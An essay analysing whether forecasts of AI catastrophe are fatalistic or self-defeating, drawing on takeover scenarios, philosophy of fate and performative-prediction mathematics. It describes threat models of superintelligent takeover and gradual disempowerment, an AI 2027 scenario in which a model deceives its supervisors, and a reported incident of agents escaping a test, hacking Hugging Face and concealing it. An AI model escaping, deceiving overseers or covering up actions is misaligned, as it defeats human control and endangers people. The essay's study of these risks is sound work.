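# Are fatalistic forecasts of AI catastrophe self-defeating?

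## What the bleak forecasts say and what their critics charge

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence will probably destroy humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. Alan Turing told a British audience in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and for decades afterwards a fairly small number of mathematicians, philosophers and novelists explored the question. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when people who build the most advanced AI systems said publicly that those systems might kill everyone.

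An AI catastrophe is the death of all or most people because of AI, whether the systems act on their own or people use them as weapons. Permanent disempowerment is an irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, with or without extinction. Philosophers count both as existential catastrophes, meaning events that end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. P(doom), which started as a dark joke among AI researchers, is an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. A bleak forecast gives a high probability to AI catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, whatever its author thinks people could do about it.

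P(doom) figures are harder to compare than they look. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance to things going "really, really badly", which is vaguer than extinction. None of the three estimates comes with a date. Most people wouldn't use "probably" for a 10% or 25% chance, but these numbers sound high because the stakes are. As Axios pointed out, almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane or a drug. Some forecasters give much higher estimates.

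### Three routes to disaster

The best-known case for a sudden takeover is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California. The "it" is superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Yudkowsky and Soares start from the way companies make AI. Engineers set up a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes those numbers until the network's outputs score well on training tasks; the engineers don't write rules for the system's behavior. Many different internal goals could produce the same good scores, so the engineers cannot be sure which goals the system has. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar carried energy, though people later invented sweeteners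 with almost no energy.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with goals even slightly different from the intended ones would have uses for the land, energy and raw materials that people live on, and a reason to stop people from shutting it down. They illustrate the danger with an invented system that escapes its developer, gathers money and human helpers, and spreads an engineered disease, but they do not claim to know how a real catastrophe would unfold. They compare this to chess, where a spectator can be confident that a far stronger player will win without being able to predict the moves. They add that engineers would get only one attempt, since a failure would kill the people who might have learned from it. They are close to certain that all this would happen if anyone built a superintelligence, and they campaign for an international agreement not to build one.

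*AI 2027* is a similar story with dates. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company that uses its AI systems to do AI research, so each generation speeds up development of the next. By late 2027 the systems are much better researchers than the staff who supervise them, and there is evidence that the newest one is deceiving those staff. A committee must decide whether to carry on, with a Chinese rival only months behind, or slow down, and the scenario has an ending for each choice. If the committee carries on, AI systems gain governments' trust, take over running the economy, and kill humanity with biological weapons in about 2030. If it slows down, the company returns to a weaker system whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in control, though a very small group of them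 holds most of the power. Even at publication, several of the authors thought 2027 was a little early. In July 2026 the same group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control with no takeover in it. They begin by asking why economies and governments serve ordinary people as well as they do. Part of their answer is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting, choosing what to buy, striking or boycotting. The larger part is that the systems cannot run without people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and the customer has money to spend because somebody wants the customer's work too. In the United States, consumers account for around 70% of spending in the economy, and labor's share of national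 income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI can do most of the work, Kulveit and colleagues argue, that arrangement comes apart in stages:

1. Firms replace people. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. Regulation pushes the same way, because employers owe minimum wages and social contributions for their staff and very little of the kind for software. People who see this coming have less reason to learn the work, which hastens the change.
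2. Consumer choice weakens. Most people get their spending money from wages. As wages shrink, so does the households' share of all spending, and producers have less reason to make what households want. Strikes lose their force when an employer can run the business without the strikers.
3. The state needs its citizens less. A government that lives on taxes from people's work has a direct interest in keeping those people healthy, educated and reasonably content. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation".
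4. Voting weakens. Elections may well continue, but companies that grew rich by replacing workers can use the money to shape policy and public opinion. AI also gives governments new means of influencing what citizens believe and do, which makes it harder for citizens to organize. And a government that does not depend on its citizens loses less by ignoring them.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could notice and reverse this loss of influence, and call the result effectively irreversible. People normally repair one system with the help of another, by voting for laws that restrain companies or using their economic weight against a bad government. In their scenario, all of these tools weaken at about the same time. Anyone who refuses to hand decisions to machines falls behind those who hand them over, so restraint by one firm or one country does not last. Tyrannies also lose a check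 that limited them in the past, because even the cruelest regimes relied on people to function and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. An economy of machines could keep growing while people went without necessities, and could outbid them for land and energy. The usual statistics could look excellent for much of this slow decline, which might end in extinction.

This scenario could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so solving alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend) would not be enough to prevent it. The argument is hard to test, though. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has ever seen societal systems run without human labor, and they call the risk "substantial" rather than giving a percentage. States that live on oil revenue are perhaps the closest precedent. Many are autocracies, but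 Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. The argument also depends on governments not redistributing income on an unprecedented scale, which is a guess about politics as much as technology.

*No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, a blog essay, makes a blunter version of the argument and extends it to the rich, whose shares in AI companies it describes as paper claims that a government at war could cancel. It predicts that human governments will lose power next, because officials are the slowest part of any decision and the states that remove them will win. The essay ends with humans as their machines' pets and suggests nothing readers can do about it.

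### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings came after OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in late July that some of its AI agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up, according to Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026). One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". On September 6 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

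Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, in which a model learns from enormous quantities of text. He posted on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, for the Associated Press, that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two of Coxon's colleagues backed him the same evening, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed all three statements. Within a week Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, two researchers who had left Google DeepMind, added their own warnings. Daily Maverick's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Chughtai, and Kanchwala (2026) summarizes Engels's warning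 in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*.

| Who | What might happen | When | Probability | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | AI "could kill us all" | By the end of the decade | None given | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment science lead, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | More than 10% | Axios |
| Samuel Marks, scalable oversight lead, Anthropic | Extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | Possibly in the next few years | None given | Axios |
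| Paul Christiano, new OpenAI board member | Permanent loss of control over superintelligence, after which most people could die | No date; if alignment does not become more robust first | "I expect", no number | Axios |
| Bilal Chughtai, formerly Google DeepMind | AI "has the potential to kill us all" | No date; time may be running out | None given | Daily Maverick |
| Josh Engels, formerly Google DeepMind | Serious harm from AI | Within five years | Real but hard to quantify | Kanchwala |

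Only Hubinger gave a number, and it was for the next decade, which runs to 2036. The claim that insiders see a greater than 10% chance of extinction by 2030 combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date. Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, does the same in its headline, although the summary underneath correctly gives Hubinger's period. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would come to only about 4% by the end of 2030. But somebody who expects superintelligence very soon would put more of the risk in the early years, so 4% is not Hubinger's view either, and a 2030 figure can't be worked out from what Hubinger wrote.

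Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that journalists hear "10%" from a senior Anthropic scientist and take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This objection seems right about the number, but it does less damage to the vaguer claim that the people building AI are frightened and have no plan they trust, since they are the best witnesses to that. Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, notes that many of the people giving these warnings went into AI because they already feared this outcome, so their agreement counts for less than it would if they had entered the field without that fear. But the concern extends beyond the safety teams to Coxon, who trained models, and Pachocki, who runs OpenAI's research.

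Skeptics also suspected that the warnings were marketing, since both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Coxon at least had little to gain from a share sale, because he had quit two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Several of the warnings also included requests that would burden the companies. Chughtai asked them to slow their race and accept more transparency, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field.

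### Two criticisms

By September 10 a reporter at Fortune (2026) was complaining of "another doomsday AI post" that left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. The underlying criticism is that people who come to believe catastrophe is likely may decide that effort is pointless and give up on preventing it. The forecast would then have worked against its author's aim, even if its probability was accurate.

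A separate criticism is that forecasters may underestimate how society would react to the danger. If a forecast assumes that governments, companies and voters will keep behaving as they do now even as the danger becomes clearer, but they would in fact react, then its probability of catastrophe is too high, whether or not anyone reads it.

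## When a forecast is fatalistic and when it is only pessimistic

A doctor may expect a patient to die because the patient keeps refusing an operation that would probably work. That forecast is pessimistic but not fatalistic, because the doctor thinks the patient could still choose the operation and would then probably survive. People who write about AI often use the two words interchangeably. A high probability of disaster isn't enough to give anyone a reason to stop trying, because that also depends on what trying would achieve.

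### Fatalism and the idle argument

In everyday speech, fatalism is an attitude of resignation toward a future that seems inevitable. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, philosophers usually use the word for the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do. Some defend this view with logic, arguing that if it is already true that a sea battle will take place on January 1, 2100, then nobody can prevent it, and that the same goes for every other event. Others argue from God's knowledge of the future.

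In *Fatalism*, Craig (1998) describes another sense of the word, in which human choices and actions have no influence on future events, and finds the idea "barely coherent" on the face of it. It is hard to believe about everything, since people's choices affect what they eat for dinner, but it makes sense about particular events, such as the next solar eclipse, whose date nobody can change. The dispute about AI concerns this limited kind of fatalism. A fatalistic forecast implies that nothing we can do would change the outcome much.

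*David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (Blog of the APA, 2019) distinguishes determinism from fatalism. Determinists believe that earlier causes fix every event, but people's decisions are among those causes. A determinist could think that a treaty would prevent an AI catastrophe and that the past has already settled whether governments will sign it.

Conee observes in *Fatalism* that we worry about bad things that might happen, and try to resign ourselves to bad things that are bound to happen. So a frightening forecast and a fatalistic one call for different reactions, even if both are about the death of everyone on Earth.

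The ancient Greeks had an argument that starts from fate and ends in doing nothing. Cicero, in *De Fato* ("On Fate"), which he wrote in 44 BC, calls it the "idle argument", because anyone who accepted it would live a life of complete inaction. It has four steps:

1. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
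3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero adds that the argument works just as well without the word "fate". It can start instead from the claim that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the idle argument. In Cicero's account, he held that some facts are simple. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. Other outcomes are fated only together with the actions that produce them. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, it doesn't follow that he will have him whether or not he sleeps with a woman. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor, so the first step of the idle argument is wrong even if the recovery is certain.

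The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges this reply "exactly right" but limited. Chrysippus showed that the doctor's visit can make a difference, but not that a patient whose every move is fated has a real choice about arranging one. Carneades, a later philosopher from the rival Academy, was dissatisfied for a related reason, and argued that some things are in our power and so not everything happens by fate. Forecasters of AI catastrophe don't need to settle that dispute, because they reason from claims about machines, companies and governments, not fate.

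Some outcomes, though, are simple facts in Chrysippus's sense. They don't depend on what people do, so a fatalistic forecast about one of them is correct. A forecast about AI can therefore be both fatalistic and true, and refuting it requires evidence that some available action would prevent the catastrophe.

### Two forecasters who both say 80%

A forecast that the chance of catastrophe is 80% is normally unconditional, meaning that it is a single probability that already includes a guess about what people will do. A reader who takes it to mean 80% whatever anyone does, and concludes that a treaty would be pointless, is making a modern version of the idle argument, with a probability in place of fate. To find out whether a treaty would help, the reader needs two conditional forecasts, one with the treaty and one without. A conditional forecast is a probability given a stated course of action,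 such as "60% if governments sign no treaty". The effect of an action is the probability of catastrophe without it minus the probability with it.

Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80%. Anna thinks it is 80% with or without an international treaty against building superintelligence. Ben thinks it is 90% without a treaty and 20% with one, but he sees only a one-in-seven chance that governments will sign. His overall forecast is the average of his two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely he thinks each situation is:

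(1/7 × 20%) + (6/7 × 90%) = 80%

Carla, who has a much sunnier view of AI, puts the risk at 2% and also thinks a treaty would make no difference.

| Forecaster | Risk without a treaty | Risk with a treaty | Chance of a treaty | Overall forecast | Effect of a treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 80% | 80% | Makes no difference | 80% | 0 points |
| Ben | 90% | 20% | 1 in 7 | 80% | 70 points |
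| Carla | 2% | 2% | Makes no difference | 2% | 0 points |

Anna's overall forecast is similar to Ben's, but she agrees with Carla about whether a treaty is worth having. Ben's forecast is high because he expects governments to pass up a treaty that would work. If a campaign doubled the chance of a treaty to two in seven, his forecast would fall from 80% to 70%, and Anna's would not change.

A forecast of catastrophe is fatalistic only if it implies that nothing people could realistically do would change the risk much. Anna is a fatalist about treaties, but she may think that better safety research would cut the risk to 30%. If so, she is not a fatalist about the catastrophe.

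The treaty itself also has to cause Ben's 70-point difference. Governments might be more likely to sign one if AI were advancing slowly, and slow progress might make the world safer anyway. Part of the gap between 90% and 20% would then be due to slow progress. The useful comparison is between signing and not signing in otherwise similar circumstances.

What counts as "small" is a matter of judgment. An action that lowered the risk of extinction from 80% to 79% would hardly change the forecast, but with eight billion people at risk, it would save 80 million lives on average. Somebody could fairly call that forecast nearly fatalistic and still have an excellent reason to act.

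Some people who argue about p(doom) already want to split the number up. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant proposes separating the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions" from the risk all things considered. This participant argues that the difficulty of handling superintelligence and the competence of the people handling it are different questions. Another participant expects the two numbers to be far apart. Ben's would be, and the gap would show how much he thinks depends on human decisions.

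Speakers often leave that part out. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests stated 95% of their forecasts openly but left about a third of their causal claims unstated. This suggests that listeners are more likely to hear the prediction than all the reasoning about what would cause the outcome. However, the causal claims cover every sort of cause and effect, so the study does not measure how often people leave out what a treaty or a pause would do.

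### Fatalism about the technology, coordination and the outcome

People can also be fatalistic about one part of the problem and hopeful about the rest. A fatalist about the technology believes that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone does to stop it. A fatalist about coordination believes that nothing will get rival companies and governments to agree on limits and keep to them. A fatalist about the outcome believes that nothing we can do would much change the chance of catastrophe.

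Many technology fatalists are optimistic about the outcome. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticizes technology leaders for promoting the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. Any leaders who believe this think that at least their own actions have an enormous effect.

A coordination fatalist may be hopeful too. Someone who has given up on treaties might expect engineers to solve the safety problem, or expect the technology to stall before it becomes dangerous. But suppose this person agrees with Ben that a treaty would cut the risk from 90% to 20%, is sure that no amount of campaigning could bring one about, and thinks nothing else would help. On this view, campaigning for a treaty would not reduce the risk at all, even though the treaty itself would reduce it by 70 points. A treaty that nobody can get doesn't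 count as something we can do, so this person's fatalism about coordination is also fatalism about the outcome.

A person can also be fatalistic about the outcome alone. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require superintelligence, so a reader could believe that governments can ban superintelligence but that weaker systems would disempower people under any policy.

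Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, is fatalistic about controlling AI. In the argument Koçak and colleagues extract from his podcast interview, keeping a superintelligence safe forever would be like writing the most complex software ever made without bugs, then keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Nobody has done that with any complex program. The system would also be changing its own code, and with an existential risk there is no second chance. Yampolskiy concludes that the problem is effectively unsolvable in the long run, and compares a solution to a perpetual motion machine.

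This leaves people free not to build the machine. It also shows less about safety work than it seems to, because research could have a large effect, such as halving the risk over the next fifty years, without guaranteeing safety. A participant in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* similarly complains that people discussing AI safety talk too much about eliminating risks and too little about reducing them.

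### Hard cases

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional forecast, though its title sounds fatalistic. The more certain Yudkowsky and Soares are of it, the more they think people would gain by not building superintelligence. If they are right, a world that never builds it avoids this particular danger altogether. Proponents of the forecast also don't seem fatalistic about coordination. According to the publisher's description of the book, it is "not too late to change course". In Bateman and Soares (2025), *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment, Soares argued that the United States, China and other countries should band together to stop superintelligence. Scott Alexander reports in *Book Review* that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think the public might rise up against AI if someone made the case plainly.

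Soares's unconditional forecast is also bleak. He told Wong (2025), in the Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, that he puts nothing into his retirement account because "I just don't expect the world to be around". Not saving for retirement is consistent with campaigning for a ban, since someone in Ben's position would do both.

The title does become fatalistic when a reader adds a second premise. If anyone who builds it kills everyone, and somebody is bound to build it, then everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares supply only the first premise. The second is the technology fatalism that O'Sullivan finds among the people building AI. A reader who has absorbed both may well despair, even though neither group told them to.

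Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a gloomier statement by Yudkowsky from 2022, that humanity will not solve alignment "or even try very hard". The quoted phrase is a prediction about effort, which resembles Ben's one-in-seven chance of a treaty. It leaves open how much good a serious attempt would do. Someone who also thought that nothing could make people try harder would be a fatalist.

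Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, apply the word "fatalistic" much more widely. They compare MIRI's *The Problem*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and a statement of research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on AI's current harms. They call MIRI's narrative "explicitly fatalistic", and in the same sentence describe it as a warning of catastrophe "unless urgent, drastic intervention is undertaken". They also find fatalism in Andreessen's faith in markets and in DAIR's view that AI will deepen inequality unless communities resist.

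A forecast of disaster is not fatalistic if it includes a real way to avoid the disaster. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's standard, a doctor who told a patient "this infection will kill you unless you take antibiotics" would be a fatalist. They seem to conflate the claim that the present course leads to disaster with the claim that nobody can change course. MIRI accepts the first claim and rejects the second, as Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge when they mention its "narrow window of opportunity" for international action.

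Oldenburg and Papyshev object that MIRI presents a global "off switch", meaning the ability to halt AI development everywhere, as the only remedy that could work. They have a good point. MIRI's position implies that this one action would have a very large effect and that almost everything else would have an effect close to zero. A reader who accepts the rest of MIRI's argument but considers a global halt politically impossible has nothing left to try. The text can therefore lead someone who is pessimistic about politics to a fatalistic conclusion, even though the text itself is not fatalistic.

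"We've run out of time" is harder to defend, at least as a headline. Soares said it to Wong in the summer of 2025, and Wong saw in such remarks a drift toward "a sort of fatalism". But Soares's full remark was about time to put sufficient technological safeguards in place, because the industry was moving too fast, so it was fatalistic only about one kind of action by one deadline. A month later, New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) carried a report in which Soares warned that time "is running out" to stop superhuman AI, which implies that some was left. An action can have less effect as a deadline approaches, so fatalism about it could be wrong in one year and right a few years later. Anyone who says that time has run out should therefore specify which action it is too late to take.

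Talk of a "permanent underclass" mixes irreversibility with inevitability. The phrase describes people who have no wealth when AI takes over most work and who can never recover their position. "Permanent" describes what happens after they lose that position, so beforehand it is a reason to act, just as people take more care near a cliff edge than near a curb. People who use the phrase often add that everyone should make money quickly while work still pays. They are fatalistic about society but quite optimistic about what one ambitious person can do. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that even the rich will not escape and offers no other way out, so it comes closest of all these examples to fatalism about the outcome.

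People who don't fear AI also claim that it is inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach, which found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive. These governments were not giving up, since they went on to call for leadership and new policies.

The claim that the race between AI developers is inevitable is narrower, and some of those developers reject it. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the most advanced AI. He could not consistently think that cooperation was hopeless, though he might think it unlikely.

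Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% risk of extinction is unconditional, so it doesn't fit under any of these headings. It would be the same whether Hubinger thought a pause would remove nearly all of the risk or none of it.

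## How a published forecast can change the outcome

Reading a forecast of AI catastrophe may lead people to behave differently than the forecaster expected. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit, as the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948).

### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Merton's best-known example is an invented bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is financially sound when a rumor spreads one Wednesday that it can't pay its depositors. No bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once, so depositors hurry to withdraw their savings before the money runs out. The growing queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails within two days. Once enough people are withdrawing their money, even a depositor who knows the rumor is false has good reason to join them.

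Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to act in ways that make it true. People now use the phrase more loosely, for any forecast whose publication helps to bring about what it predicts, even if the forecast was partly true from the start. For example, a rumor can make an already weak bank fail. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, the philosopher Karl Popper later called such influence the "Oedipus effect". In the myth, Laius hears that his son will kill him and abandons the baby, so Oedipus doesn't recognize his father when they meet.

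Self-fulfilling forecasts are hard to expose, because the predicted outcome, such as a bank's collapse, appears to prove them right. Merton tested one by looking for places where people had stopped acting on the belief. White union members in the United States had kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Unions and many employers had shut these workers out of ordinary jobs, so thousands took work from companies whose staff were on strike. In industries where unions began to admit Black workers, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared. Nobody can make this kind of comparison for a forecast of human extinction.

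Merton doubted that telling people the truth would do much to stop a self-fulfilling prophecy. He put more faith in changing institutions, and cited the history of American bank failures. An average of 635 banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and the average was 2,276 in the four years around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after Congress introduced federal deposit insurance and other banking laws, it was 28. Many of the weakest banks were already gone by then, so insurance may not explain the whole drop, but the reasoning is sound because insured depositors have less reason to withdraw their money when they hear a rumor.

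### Two meanings of "self-defeating"

A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Merton called this a "suicidal prophecy", though it is more commonly called a self-negating forecast. If engineers warn that a river will flood a town, and the town builds dikes and stays dry, people may mock the engineers for a false alarm, as some did after the warnings about the year-2000 computer bug.

A warning's effect is even harder to judge when the forecast is a probability. If a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 80% and no catastrophe happens, the warning may have cut the risk to 30%, it may have done nothing and people were lucky, or the 80% may have been much too high to begin with.

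Writers call a forecast "self-defeating" when it makes itself false, and also when it works against its author's aim. Making itself false may not be a failure, because someone who warns of an AI catastrophe usually wants to prevent one. If the warning leads governments to reduce the risk, the published estimate becomes wrong, but the author gets the result they wanted. If readers instead give up on work that would have made them safer, the estimate may turn out to be accurate, but the forecast is self-defeating in the second sense.

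A forecast can be self-defeating in both senses at once. An expert might announce that the risk is only 5%, hoping to keep everyone calm and safe. If companies then drop their precautions and the risk rises to 40%, the announcement has made itself false and done harm.

A more accurate forecast can therefore be less useful. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog essay, gives the example of climate scientists, whose warnings have helped to bring about investment in clean technology and so made the worst outcomes less likely. A forecast that allowed for this investment would be more accurate, but the scientists worry that it would also be less alarming and so weaken the pressure to invest more.

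### Can a published number stay true?

A published forecast can change what people do and still be accurate. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper from the same year, proved that some accurate public forecast exists as long as the outcome responds smoothly to what the forecaster publishes. According to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because forecasts change what people do.

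If p is the published probability of a catastrophe and f(p) is the real probability once people have read the forecast and reacted, the forecast is accurate when f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a value of p a fixed point of f.

Suppose the risk would be 80% if forecasters published 0%, and each extra point in the published figure frightens people into reducing the risk by half a point:

f(p) = 80% − p/2

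Suppose publishing a forecast of 80% leads people to reduce the risk to 40%, while publishing 40% leaves the risk at 60%. Neither forecast is accurate. A published forecast of 53⅓% would be, because people would do just enough to make the risk 53⅓%.

The general proof for a single probability is short:

1. Take the gap between the real risk and the published risk, f(p) − p.
2. If the published figure is 0%, the gap is zero or positive, because the real risk can't be below 0%.
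3. If the published figure is 100%, the gap is zero or negative, because the real risk can't be above 100%.
4. Suppose f is continuous, meaning that the real risk never jumps when the published figure changes by a tiny amount. Then the gap doesn't jump either, so it can't get from positive to negative without being zero somewhere. At that figure, the forecast is accurate.

The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology that covers forecasts of many numbers at once.

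The proof doesn't show how to find the accurate number. Forecasters would need to know how society would react to every figure they might publish, but in practice they can observe only the reaction to the one they do publish. The smoothness condition also doesn't always hold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

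Computer scientists took up the problem much later, because machine learning predictions affect the people they are about. A navigation app that predicts an empty road may fill it with cars. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Engineers usually deal with this by retraining the system on new data collected after each prediction. Predictions are "performatively stable" if retraining on the data they produce would not change them.

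In the example above, a forecaster who starts at 80% and keeps correcting the figure would publish 40%, 60%, 50% and 55%, gradually approaching 53⅓%. But if each published point reduced the risk by two points instead of half a point, every correction would overshoot by more than the last, and the forecaster would end up alternating between 0% and 80%. Perdomo and colleagues found conditions under which retraining converges, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that it does for a broad class of learning algorithms. But those algorithms learn over many rounds of prediction and outcome. Forecasters of human extinction can revise their estimates as society reacts, but they can never compare an estimate with the outcome and try again.

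### A model with a trap

A forecast can remain accurate after it is published and still do great harm. Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is 80% if people make no serious effort to prevent it and 30% if they do. They make the effort only when the published forecast is between 20% and 75%, because a lower forecast makes them complacent and a higher one makes them resigned. Publishing a forecast of 80% would therefore keep the probability at 80%, even though publishing 30% would lower it to 30%.

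| Published forecast | What people do | Real risk | Is the forecast accurate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Nothing, because they feel safe | 80% | No |
| 30% | Make the effort | 30% | Yes |
| 50% | Make the effort | 30% | No |
| 80% | Nothing, because they have given up | 80% | Yes |

Forecasts of 30% and 80% are both accurate once published, but the 80% forecast stays accurate because people who hear it give up. A forecast of 50% is inaccurate but does as much good as the 30% forecast. So in this model, a forecaster who knows how people will react doesn't have to choose between honesty and usefulness.

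A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can fall into the trap by first publishing a low figure, such as 10%. People relax, the forecaster sees that the real risk is 80% and corrects the figure, and people go from complacency to resignation. If the first figure is 50%, the same method leads to 30% and stays there. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes more generally that the fixed point such a method reaches can depend on where it starts. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, compares stable points to echo chambers, because nothing people hear there challenges what they believe. In the trap, the forecaster sees that nobody is acting and correctly concludes that the risk is still 80%.

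Rewarding forecasters for accuracy might make this worse. One common measure is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a catastrophe as 1 and its absence as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who publishes 30% in this model can expect a score of

(0.3 × 0.7²) + (0.7 × 0.3²) = 0.21

and one who publishes 80% can expect

(0.8 × 0.2²) + (0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.16

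The forecaster gets the better score by publishing 80%, because an outcome that is 80% likely is easier to predict than one that is 30% likely. Extinction would leave no forecaster to reward, but the problem could matter for smaller disasters or for AI systems trained as forecasters. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* therefore looks at methods in which the forecast is chosen as if it did not affect the outcome, so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering toward one fixed point over another.

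The harm from publishing a forecast of 80% depends on what people would have believed without it. If they thought the risk was 50% and were working to reduce it, the forecast fulfils itself by ending their work, which raises the risk from 30% to 80%. If they were doing nothing, the risk stays at 80%, and the harm is a missed opportunity, since a forecast of 30% would have led them to act. A critic who says that a bleak forecast fulfilled itself therefore needs some idea of what people would have done without it.

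The trap also depends entirely on people becoming resigned at high figures. If they made the effort at every published figure from 20% upward, publishing 80% would bring the risk down to 30%. The 80% forecast would then be wrong, but it would have achieved its author's aim, and 30% would be the only figure that was accurate once published. A forecaster who started at 10% would correct it to 80%, frighten everyone into action, correct it again to 30%, and stop there. The thresholds here are invented, and experiments would be needed to find out whether real people become resigned at high figures.

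Now suppose that people are harder to alarm and make an effort only if the published figure is 40% or higher. Any forecast below 40% leaves the risk at 80%, and any forecast of 40% or more reduces it to 30%, so no published number is accurate. A forecaster who kept correcting the figure would alternate between publishing 30% and 80%.

This doesn't contradict the 1954 theorem, because the response isn't continuous. Just below 40%, the real risk is about 40 points higher than the published one. At 40% it is suddenly 10 points lower, so the gap goes from positive to negative without ever being zero. (The model with the trap has jumps too, at 20% and 75%, and it still has two accurate forecasts. Continuity guarantees that an accurate forecast exists, but one may exist without it.)

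Perdomo proved in 2025 that forecasters can get around jumps by randomizing. In this case, a forecaster could publish 39.9% with a probability of 20%, and 40% with a probability of 80%. The average risk would be

(20% × 80%) + (80% × 30%) = 40%

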